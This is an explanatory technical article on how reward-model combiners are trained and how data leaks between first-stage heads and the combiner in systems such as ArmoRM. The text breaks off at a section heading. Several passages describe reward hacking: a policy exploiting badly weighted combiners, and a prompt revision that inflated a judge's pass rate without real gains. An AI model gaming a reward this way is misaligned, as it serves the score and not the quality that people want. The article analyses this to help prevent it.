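# Leakage and overfitting when a reward model's combiner is trained separately from its heads

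## What is a reward model combiner, and what is trained in each stage?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. In training, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Unit tests can check code, and a known answer can check arithmetic, but no program checks whether advice is sound or an explanation is clear. For such qualities, developers collect judgements from people or another language model and fit a reward model to them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys all of these sources of reward and treats each as an imperfect stand-in for what people want.

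A reward model combiner is a function that turns a response's scores on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, into the single number that training requires. Reward models that output only one score don't need a combiner. Developers can set the combiner by hand or fit it to data, and some fit it in a second round of training, after the model has learned to score the attributes.

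### Learning from preferences and from ratings

A reward model usually starts as a language model that can already write text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, removed the final layer, which turns internal features into word probabilities, and trained the model to output one number instead. The remaining layers of the language model are the backbone, which maps a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ to a list of features $f(x,y)$, often several thousand numbers long. A head is the small component on top that turns those features into one score, in the simplest case by a weighted sum, $s(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y) + b$.

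Training needs labels, and these come in two main kinds. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator liked better. The standard way to learn from such pairs goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

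Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward. Training then looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss over $N$ pairs:

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

A pair adds 0.69 to the sum when its two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. As Lambert notes when deriving the loss in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The constant can differ between prompts, so a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

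Ratings carry more detail. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a public dataset from NVIDIA in which at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They put five linear heads on one backbone and trained the whole model by squared error. With $a_{ik}$ for the rating of response $i$ on attribute $k$, the attribute regression loss is

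$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k(x_i,y_i) - a_{ik}\big)^2$$

A head that outputs 3.1 for a response rated 4 adds 0.81 to the sum. Scores from different prompts are comparable because the target is a point on a fixed scale.

Both kinds of label contain noise, the part of a label that does not reflect the quality being measured. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In HelpSteer2, agreement after heavy filtering was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some attributes therefore have far more label noise than others.

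### From several scores to one

The simplest combiner is a weighted sum of the $K$ head scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

For example, a reward model might compare two responses to the prompt "How much paracetamol can I take for a toothache?" Response A gives a full dosing schedule and several ways to get stronger relief. Response B is shorter. It gives the daily limit and warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The example below uses hypothetical scores from three heads and two sets of weights.

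| Head | Response A | Response B | Weights favouring helpfulness | Weights favouring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.27 and B scores 2.69, so the reward model ranks A higher. With the second set, A scores 2.43 and B scores 3.13, so the ranking reverses even though the head scores are the same. If the weight on correctness stays at 0.3 and the other two weights share the remaining 0.7, the ranking reverses when the weight on helpfulness drops below about 0.42.

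Developers can fix such weights without using data. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains five heads and takes their plain average, so each head has a weight of one fifth. Developers can also use data to choose weights that then stay fixed. The NVIDIA group used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence because these weights best separated chosen from rejected responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. Developers can also avoid weights by using a single head. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that a model with only the helpfulness head scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.4 for all five.

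The next step is to learn the weights. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, prompted a language model to score responses on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, added the length of the response, and fitted the 14 weights by logistic regression on preference pairs:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\big(s_k(x,y_1) - s_k(x,y_2)\big)\Big)$$

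This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted sum of scores as the reward. In the toothache example, if the annotator chose response B, the pair adds 1.02 to the loss under the weights favouring helpfulness and 0.40 under the weights favouring safety. Training on that pair therefore raises the weight on safety, where B scores two points higher, and lowers the weight on helpfulness, where B scores 1.2 points lower. Every learned combiner learns from its training pairs in this way which head scores go along with being chosen.

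A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "helpfulness counts for little once safety is poor". A small neural network over the scores can:

$$R(x,y) = v^\top \phi\big(U s(x,y) + c\big) + d$$

where $U$, $v$, $c$ and $d$ are fitted numbers and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained such a network on scores from ten prompted language models, to predict ratings that another language model produced in the role of various people. The network explained 57.8% of the variance in those ratings, against 49.8% for a rescaled plain average. An additive model, which bends each score separately and then sums them, reached 57.5%, so nearly all of the gain came without any interaction between the scores.

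The most flexible of the common forms is the gate, a combiner whose weights depend on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y), \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(G(f(x))\big)$$

The gate $G$ is a neural network that takes the backbone's features of the prompt alone, and the softmax function turns its outputs into positive weights that sum to one. A gate could favour safety for the toothache question and helpfulness for a question about spreadsheets. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave ArmoRM, the best-known model of this type, a gate because they considered fixed weights too rigid to suit both risky prompts and mathematics problems (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a Turkish legal reward model with the same design. It has five heads and a gate that changes their weights according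 to the legal domain or type of question.

The forms of combiner differ greatly in how many parameters they have. A weighted sum of ten scores has ten. A network with 16 hidden units over the same ten scores has 193. A gate with a single linear layer that maps 4,096 backbone features to three weights has 12,291.

### Training in two stages or in one

In two-stage training, the developer first fits the heads to their labels, with or without further training of the backbone, and then freezes them so that their parameters no longer change. The second stage runs the frozen heads over a set of preference pairs, records their scores, and fits only the combiner to those scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss. Statisticians call the general method of training a second model on the predictions of earlier ones "stacking." Two-stage training saves computation because the resource-intensive backbone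 has to process each response only once. It also lets the heads learn from ratings while the combiner learns from preferences. The legal reward model is trained in this order. Its heads first learn five quality dimensions from scored examples, and its gate then learns from response pairs how much each dimension should count.

In joint training, the developer adds up the losses and each training step adjusts all the parts together, so an error in the final reward can also change the heads and the backbone. The term also covers training several heads together on a shared backbone and combining their outputs with a simple fixed rule. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, do this with one head for overall preference and a group of heads for attributes. They train the heads and the backbone to minimize the sum of the Bradley-Terry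 loss and the attribute regression loss. For the final reward, they use the preference head alone, the mean of the attribute heads, or an average of the two.

### Overfitting, leakage and reward hacking

A model overfits when it learns chance features of its training examples, including label noise, and so does worse on new examples than on old ones. Reward models overfit easily. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs that share the same few responses. Shuffling these pairs into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass over the data, and keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch fixed the problem. According to Lambert, reward models are commonly trained for only one pass to avoid overfitting. Small heads can overfit too. Each head in the smaller version of Multi-Head ProbeRM has 30,720 weights and learns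 from 18,800 responses. A linear head with more weights than examples can generally reproduce its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise, unless training is constrained. Multi-Head ProbeRM constrains it by penalizing large weights and stopping early.

Here, leakage means that information about the combiner's training labels reaches the combiner through heads or a backbone fitted to those labels. Suppose a generous rater gave response B a 4 for safety where most raters would have given it a 3. A head trained on this rating might score B at 3.5, while a copy of the head that never trained on B would score it at 3.0. The extra half point comes from the rater's generosity. If the same rater also chose B over A, the extra half point raises the score of the response that the combiner's label marks as preferred. Ratings and preference labels can be linked even more closely, because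 developers often derive the labels from the ratings. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA made preference pairs from HelpSteer2 by marking the response with the higher helpfulness rating as chosen. They used these pairs to train a policy, but a combiner fitted to them would learn from labels derived from the same ratings that its helpfulness head had trained on.

In most writing on machine learning, leakage is an evaluation problem in which test examples, or information about them, get into the training data and make a model look better than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) lists many routes, from having no test set to choosing features on training and test data together. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) sorts leaks by statistical mechanism into estimation, selection and memorization. The leak into a combiner most resembles memorization, but it happens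 between two stages of training, so it can damage the combiner's weights even when the test set is clean, regardless of the test score.

Preference leakage is a bias in language models used as judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same large models to judge the results. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged two versions of Mistral 7B, each judge's win rate for the version trained on its own text was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates. The excess disappeared when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The bias comes from a relationship between the model that wrote the training text and the model that judges, and it doesn't require heads or a combiner.

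Reward hacking can occur when a policy trains against a faulty reward. The reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. Some definitions, including the one in Wang and colleagues' survey, require quality to fall, but the wider definition covers cases that matter in practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting words the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

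A policy can exploit wrong weights in a combiner in the same way. Under the weights favouring helpfulness, it gains 0.6 reward for each extra point of helpfulness and loses only 0.1 for each point of safety it gives up, whether or not people would accept that trade. In two-stage training, the combiner learns its weights from the heads' scores on the second stage's examples, which can cause problems if the heads were trained on the same examples.

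## Which reward models use a separately trained combiner, and what data do the stages share?

Several published reward models train their heads first and then fit a combiner. Many of them follow ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), released in June 2024. Its backbone, heads and gate were trained on public datasets, with heavy overlap between the three stages. Some later systems reused both its training method and its data. Others keep part of the data separate, or use scores from a prompted language model and so have no heads to train.

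### How ArmoRM turns 19 scores into one reward

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on the reward model from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). That model is a version of Llama-3 8B, Meta's open language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues used its parameters as the backbone and added 19 linear heads. The heads' input features are the last layer's output at the final token (word or piece of a word) of the response, a list of 4,096 numbers.

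The ArmoRM paper gives a general formula for training the backbone and heads together, but in the experiment the team froze the backbone and fitted only the heads. They ran the backbone once over every rated response, saved the features, and solved an ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

The ratings come from eight datasets with different scales, so the team rescaled them all to a range of 0 to 1. No response has ratings for all 19 attributes, and each head learns only from responses rated on its attribute. The team also kept similar attributes separate when different raters had judged them, so ArmoRM has one helpfulness head for HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset rated by 200 people in the United States, and another for UltraFeedback, a larger dataset rated by GPT-4.

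Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity. The gate can't correct for this, because its softmax function produces only positive weights and a positive weight on verbosity can't become a penalty. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a share of the verbosity head's score from each score before the gate combines them:

$$s'_k(x,y) = s_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, s_{\mathrm{verb}}(x,y)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is chosen so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. Suppose $\lambda_k$ is 0.5 for a helpfulness head. A long response with 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.70 for verbosity drops to $0.80 - 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.45$, while a shorter one with 0.75 and 0.40 drops to $0.75 - 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.55$ and now scores higher. This step uses head scores on UltraFeedback but no preference labels, and it fits only one number per head.

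In the second stage the team froze the heads as well and trained the gate, a neural network with three hidden layers, on preference pairs. The gate reads the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra fitted number, $\beta$:

$$L_{\mathrm{gate}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(R(x_i,y_{c,i}) - R(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)\Big), \qquad R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s'_k(x,y)$$

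The extra number, $\beta$, multiplies the difference between two rewards. The ratings run from 0 to 1 and the gate's weights sum to one, so two rewards can easily differ by only a few hundredths. A difference of 0.02 gives a preference probability of 0.505 without $\beta$ and 0.88 with $\beta$ at its starting value of 100.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, close to the 89.3 of an NVIDIA reward model with 340 billion parameters. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler combiner with 19 learned weights that stay the same for every prompt. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model scored the chosen response higher. Prior Sets, a group of older test sets, has half weight in the overall score.

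| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 heads with fixed learned weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 heads with the gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The heads with fixed weights beat the original model by 1.3 points, and the gate added 4.1 more. Nearly all of the gate's gain came from Chat Hard and Reasoning, which RewardBench describes as the hardest categories. Both combiners learned in the same setup from the same frozen heads, so the comparison measures the benefit of letting the weights vary with the prompt. It doesn't test whether either combiner would have learned different weights from out-of-fold scores.

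### What the backbone, heads and gate trained on

The next table compares the training data of ArmoRM's heads and gate with that of its backbone. The heads learn from rated responses, and the gate and backbone learn from pairs. Wang and colleagues do not report the size of the gate's PKU-SafeRLHF data, so the table uses the count from Dong and colleagues.

| Dataset | Heads trained on it | Rated responses for the heads | Pairs for the gate | Pairs for the backbone |
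|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 5 | 240,000 | 340,000 | 340,000 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 5 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 35,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Argilla-Capybara | 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Argilla-Math | 1, shared with UltraFeedback | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Prometheus | 1 | 200,000 | none | none |
| Prometheus 2 | none | none | 200,000 | none |
| BeaverTails-30k | 1 | 30,000 | none | none |
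| Argilla-OpenOrca | 1 | 13,000 | none | 7,000 |
| HH-RLHF | none | none | 157,000 | 115,000 |
| SHP | none | none | 93,000 | 93,000 |
| PRM-Phase-2 | none | none | 80,000 | none |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | none | none | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| UltraInteract | none | none | none | 162,000 |
| Total | 19 | about 585,000 | about 1,001,000 | about 849,000 |

The first five datasets trained both the heads and the gate, and supply about 444,000 of the gate's pairs, or 44%. If the Prometheus 2 pairs reuse responses from Prometheus, the overlap rises to about 644,000 pairs. BeaverTails-30k and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K may also share responses, since Wang and colleagues cite the same source for both.

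The counts for UltraFeedback leave little doubt that the heads and the gate trained on many of the same responses, which the dataset's name appearing in both training lists would not prove by itself. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, or roughly 254,000 responses, and the heads trained on 240,000 of them. The four responses to each prompt make six possible pairs, or about 382,000 pairs in total, and the gate trained on 340,000 of those. In most of the gate's pairs, both responses must have been in the UltraFeedback heads' training data.

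Wang and colleagues don't describe a held-out split that would keep the gate's examples out of the heads' training data. The training code was released in September 2024 as part of RLHFlow's *RLHF-Reward-Modeling* (2024), an open-source collection of recipes for reward models. The code could contain a split that the paper leaves out, so the paper alone doesn't establish whether the two stages share examples.

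The backbone's training data overlaps with the gate's even more than the heads' data does. Dong and colleagues trained several reward models, but only one has exactly the RewardBench category scores that Wang and colleagues report for their backbone. That model was trained on the ten datasets in the last column, eight of which were also used to train the gate. Assuming the backbone's HH-RLHF pairs are among the gate's, those eight datasets contain about 680,000 shared pairs, or about two thirds of the gate's training data. The backbone was trained on these pairs with the same preference labels that the gate is later trained to predict.

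The gate can therefore receive information, through the backbone, from data that no head was trained on. SHP is a dataset of Reddit answers labeled by which answer more users preferred. No ArmoRM head was trained on SHP ratings, but the backbone had already learned features that rank the preferred SHP answers higher. Refitting the heads on separate data would not remove those features.

The backbone had limited opportunity to memorize individual labels, because Dong and colleagues trained it for a single pass of about 1,660 updates, with 512 pairs per update and a low learning rate. However, each UltraFeedback response appears in about 2.7 pairs, so the backbone saw responses more than once during that pass. Similar repetition caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit, though each of its responses could appear in as many as eight pairs.

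### Preference labels made from the heads' ratings

For most of the data that ArmoRM's two stages share, the combiner's labels are derived from the same GPT-4 ratings used to train its heads. The data comes from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated each response on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave it an overall score. All five ratings are regression targets for the heads. Wang and colleagues explain that developers turn these ratings into preferences by comparing either two responses' overall scores or their averages on the other four attributes.

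The label noise is therefore the same in both stages. Let a rating be the sum of a response's real quality and an error, $a_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i$. For two responses to one prompt, the preference label marks the first as chosen when

$$(q_1 - q_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2) > 0$$

The first-stage head fits the ratings $a_1$ and $a_2$, so it trains on the same two errors that affect the preference label. Suppose the correct rating for both responses is 7, but GPT-4 rates them 8 and 6. The preference label then reflects only the errors. A head trained without these ratings would have no basis for favouring either response. If the head did train on them and learned a tenth of each error, it would output 7.1 and 6.9, which is the same ranking as the label.

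Dong and colleagues, who processed the pairs that the ArmoRM team used, built the HelpSteer pairs from ratings too. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback together supply about 377,000 of the 444,000 shared pairs. HH-RLHF's annotators instead compared two responses directly, and no ArmoRM head was trained on ratings of those responses.

Errors are most likely to determine a label when two responses are close in quality. Dong and colleagues removed pairs with small rating margins from the datasets that have ratings, because they considered such labels noisy. This should reduce the problem, but the filter can't have removed much of UltraFeedback, since about 89% of all possible pairs remained and the missing 11% include exact ties.

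ArmoRM's overlap is also uneven across heads. For an UltraFeedback pair, the five UltraFeedback heads give in-sample predictions, while the other 14 had no ratings of those responses to train on. For a CodeUltraFeedback pair, the five code heads give the in-sample predictions. The gate takes the prompt as input, and programming prompts differ from general ones, so the gate could learn to give more weight to the heads trained on each kind. Heads trained on code probably do score code better, which is a good reason to give them more weight on programming prompts. But their in-sample advantage pushes the weights in the same direction, and the Bradley-Terry loss can't separate the two effects. The size of the in-sample effect depends on how much each head fit the errors in its training ratings. The UltraFeedback heads probably fit little of that error, because they had almost 60 ratings for each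 weight.

### The same recipe with fewer ratings per head

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, rebuilt ArmoRM to predict a range of plausible ratings for each attribute. The Quantile Reward Model uses the same frozen backbone, the same 19 attributes and the same two lists of datasets. Its first stage has 361 linear models, 19 for each attribute, which estimate every fifth percentile of the rating from the 5th to the 95th. Each model learns its percentile through the relative penalties for predicting too low and too high. For the 90th percentile, the penalty for predicting too low is nine times the penalty for predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that about 90% of ratings fall below.

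Dorka then froze these models and trained a gate on preference pairs. The gate's weights combine the percentiles of the attributes into one distribution, and the mean of that distribution is the reward. Because a mean of weighted sums is a weighted sum of means, the reward simplifies to

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, \bar{Q}_k(x,y)$$

where $\bar{Q}_k$ is the average of the 19 percentiles for attribute $k$. For the purposes of the Bradley-Terry loss, the gate again combines one number per attribute, and those numbers again come from models fitted to ratings of many of the same responses.

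To save computation, Dorka used at most 60,000 ratings per attribute. This reduces the overlap on UltraFeedback, where each head trains on at most a quarter of the ratings. If the selection was random, a given head had seen both responses in about 6% of pairs and at least one in about 44%. The cap doesn't affect HelpSteer, CodeUltraFeedback or Argilla-Capybara, which all have fewer than 60,000 rated responses, and it doesn't change the backbone's overlap with the gate. Dorka also added a penalty that shrinks the heads' weights and sets many to zero. This should make the heads fit less of the error in the ratings, although a smaller sample gives each rating more influence.

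The Quantile Reward Model averaged 91.2 on the four main RewardBench categories, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM. The smaller overlap may have contributed to the 0.4-point gain, but Dorka also changed the loss, the penalty on the heads and how the gate was trained, so the gain can't be attributed to any single change.

### Keeping the human labels apart

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) divides its preference labels between the stages. It is a reward model for mostly Chinese conversations, built from Qwen-1.8B-Chat, a small open model from Alibaba. A router first assigns each prompt to one of five kinds of task, such as roleplay or text creation. Each kind of task has its own reward model, which Quan trained in three phases.

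The first phase trains all the parameters of a base model on 60% of the task's human preference data. In the second, Quan makes several copies of that model and trains each to judge one aspect of the task. Roleplay has six, including empathy and conversational sense. Each copy is trained with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The third phase freezes these models and trains a two-layer network to combine the copies, using the remaining 40% of the human preference data.

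The combiner's human labels are therefore new to the rest of the model, but the responses are not. For the second phase, Quan obtained labels for each aspect from Ernie Bot, a commercial language model from Baidu. Ernie Bot compared every response pair in the task's data, including the 40% set aside for the combiner. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and Quan kept only the pairs where the two judgments agreed.

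This arrangement should prevent most of the sharing found in ArmoRM. A human annotator's mistake on a pair in the 40% could not have entered the copies. But the copies may still reproduce Ernie Bot's judgements better on those pairs than on new ones. If so, the combiner learns from more accurate scores than it will receive later. Quan's network is also more exposed to this problem than a weighted sum would be, because it receives the internal features each copy used to compute its score, joined into one long list.

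Accuracy on roleplay test pairs was 56% after the first phase and peaked at 68% in the third. The full system beat the alternatives by 6 to 8 points overall. Quan didn't train a version in which the combiner reused the first 60% of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the split helped. Some of the rise from 56% to 68% may come from the additional human labels in the third phase.

### Scores from a prompted language model

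A combiner can also use scores from a model that never trained on the task's labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI to control how a chatbot refuses unsafe requests. They broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". A prompted language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. Further features combine these probabilities into classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable". A request that calls for a firm refusal has 20 features in all.

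The combiner is a weighted sum of these features $\phi_k$, added to the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{k} w_k\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

Only the weights $w_k$ are fitted in this stage. Mu and colleagues used a hinge loss, which for a better response $y_a$ and a worse one $y_b$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

If the better response leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the lead is a full point.

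The training data for the weights are synthetic. A language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two faulty refusals, and one response with the forbidden content. The written policy determines how they should rank. Separately, the researchers adjusted the grader's prompts by hand until it did well on 518 responses they had labelled. The helpfulness model was trained on human comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. No other part of the system was trained on the rankings used to fit the weights, so the leak in ArmoRM does not occur here.

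The grader's mistakes can also affect the weights through the target rankings. Mu and colleagues used the grader, along with other filters, to check that each synthetic response had the requested traits. If the grader misses a judgmental phrase, the response can pass the check as a perfect refusal. The same grader then supplies the features for that response and is likely to miss the phrase again. The features and the target ranking then agree because of a shared mistake, and nothing in the combiner's training data reveals it. Out-of-fold predictions wouldn't help, because the grader never trained on these examples. A held-out test set made in the same way would contain the same mistakes.

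The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly on the 518 responses that were also used to adjust its prompts, so its accuracy on other responses may be lower. In a separate check, human evaluators found that a policy trained with the rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%.

The compositional preference model of Go and colleagues and the multi-judge network of Sprejer and colleagues also take their scores from prompted models and fit only the combiner's weights. Neither trains heads that could learn the errors in the combiner's labels.

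### Later systems

Dorka's later release of the Quantile Reward Model applies the ArmoRM recipe to a newer backbone, a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. The heads predict the five HelpSteer2 attributes, and the gate learned from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, which has about 80,000 preference pairs. The heads and gate now use datasets with different names, which is an improvement if the Skywork pairs contain no HelpSteer2 responses. The backbone and the preference set have the same version number, v0.2, which suggests that Skywork trained the backbone on the same pairs that later trained the gate.

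In January 2025 RLHFlow released a reward model with a decision tree, also at 27 billion parameters, which scored 95.4 on RewardBench. A decision tree replaces weights with a series of threshold tests. The first test might be whether one response scores at least half a point higher on helpfulness, and the result would determine whether the next test is on correctness or verbosity. Training picks the tests that best separate chosen from rejected responses, so in-sample head scores can distort a tree as well as a gate. The Turkish legal reward model from 2026 keeps ArmoRM's gate but has five heads instead of 19.

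### The systems compared by shared data

| System | First stage learns from | Combiner learns from | What the stages share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Ratings of about 585,000 responses | About 1 million preference pairs | Five datasets with about 444,000 pairs, most with labels made from the heads' ratings. The backbone also trained on about 680,000 of the pairs. |
| Quantile Reward Model | The same datasets, with at most 60,000 ratings per attribute | The same datasets as ArmoRM's gate | The same five datasets, but fewer UltraFeedback ratings per head. The backbone is the same. |
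| Quantile Reward Model, 27B version | HelpSteer2 ratings | About 80,000 Skywork preference pairs | Possibly the gate's pairs, through the backbone |
| DMoERM | 60% of the human preferences, and Ernie Bot's labels on all response pairs | The other 40% of the human preferences | Response pairs, but no human labels |
| Rule Based Rewards | No training. Researchers adjusted the grader's prompts on 518 responses. | Four synthetic responses for each of about 6,700 prompts | No training examples, but the grader helped select the synthetic responses |
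| Compositional preference model | No training. A prompted model gives the scores. | Preference pairs | No training examples |

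## Why does a combiner trust heads that have seen its training labels?

A combiner weights each head according to how well its scores agree with the labels in the combiner's training data. If a head was trained on the same labels, some of that agreement comes from memorization and won't recur on new responses. Least squares and the Bradley-Terry loss don't distinguish this agreement from the kind that generalizes, so they give the head too much weight. The original design for stacking avoids the problem by scoring each example only with models that weren't trained on it.

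### How Wolpert built the second stage's training data

Researchers with one dataset and several learning methods typically used cross-validation to estimate each method's error on examples left out of its training, then kept the method with the lowest error. In *Stacked Generalization* (1992), Wolpert instead trained a second model on the methods' predictions. He called the original methods level 0 and the second model level 1.

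One of his experiments predicted how an English speaker would pronounce the middle letter in a window of seven letters. Three first-stage models each took one letter as input: the third, fourth or fifth. They were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time, respectively, on 2,189 test windows. Cross-validation would have picked the model with 69%. A second-stage model that took the three predictions as input was right 88% of the time.

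Each training example for the second-stage model pairs the first-stage models' predictions for one original example with the correct answer. Wolpert obtains these predictions by training the first-stage models on all the other examples and then having them predict the one left out. He explains that the predictions will generally differ from the correct answer because the models haven't trained on that example, and so "we have just learned something" about how the models err.

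Predictions on training examples can fail to show a combiner which models will do well on new inputs. Wolpert mostly assumes noise-free labels, and he points out that a lookup table can then reproduce its training data perfectly. In one of his examples, the correct output is the sum of three inputs, so the correct output for (1, 2, 0) is 3. Suppose one first-stage model has learned to add the inputs, and another stores the training examples and outputs 0 for everything else. Both output 3 for the training example (1, 2, 0), but for the new input (2, 2, 1), the first outputs 5 and the second outputs 0. Because the two models' in-sample predictions are identical, a combiner trained only on those predictions could not learn to favor the model that adds.

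Wolpert warned that "many aspects of stacked generalization are, at present, 'black art.'" His examples were the choice of first-stage models, second-stage model, and numbers to pass between them. Ting and Witten (1999) later studied the last two. Wolpert did not list the use of left-out examples. His procedure begins by splitting the data into two parts, which he says usually don't overlap.

### A worked example with two heads

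Label noise makes the problem worse, because a head that has copied noise can look better than a head that measures quality perfectly. Let a rating be $y = s + e$, where $s$ is the response's real quality and $e$ is independent noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Head A outputs $s$. Head B is more flexible and has absorbed half of the noise $e$ in its training labels, so it outputs $s + 0.5e$ on those examples. On a new response, it outputs $s + 0.5e'$, where $e'$ has the same variance as $e$ but comes from other training labels and is unrelated to the noise in the new label. For instance, head B might score a new response too high because the response resembles one that a generous rater overrated.

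The table shows the four combinations of $s$ and $e$ when each is either 1 or −1. The last column is twice head B's score minus head A's score.

| Quality $s$ | Noise $e$ | Label $y$ | Head A | Head B in-sample | 2B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

The last column equals the label in every row, so least squares gives head A a weight of −1 and head B a weight of 2, with zero training error. These weights work because the heads differ only by noise, $B - A = 0.5e$. Doubling this difference and adding head A's score gives the label, $s + e$. Head A gets a negative weight even though its scores are perfect, because subtracting them isolates the noise in head B.

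On new responses the same weights give

$$2(s + 0.5e') - s = s + e'$$

The combiner's error against the new label is $e' - e$, which has a variance of 2. Head A's error has a variance of 1, the lowest possible, since nothing can predict the new label's noise. The combiner doubles the variance by adding noise that head A didn't have. Measured against real quality, the combiner's reward is as noisy as a single raw rating.

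If the combiner trains on out-of-fold scores, which come from a copy of head B that didn't train on the example, head B's score is $s + 0.5e'$ during training too. Least squares then gives head A a weight of 1 and head B a weight of 0, and the error on new responses is 1.

### Where the wrong weights come from

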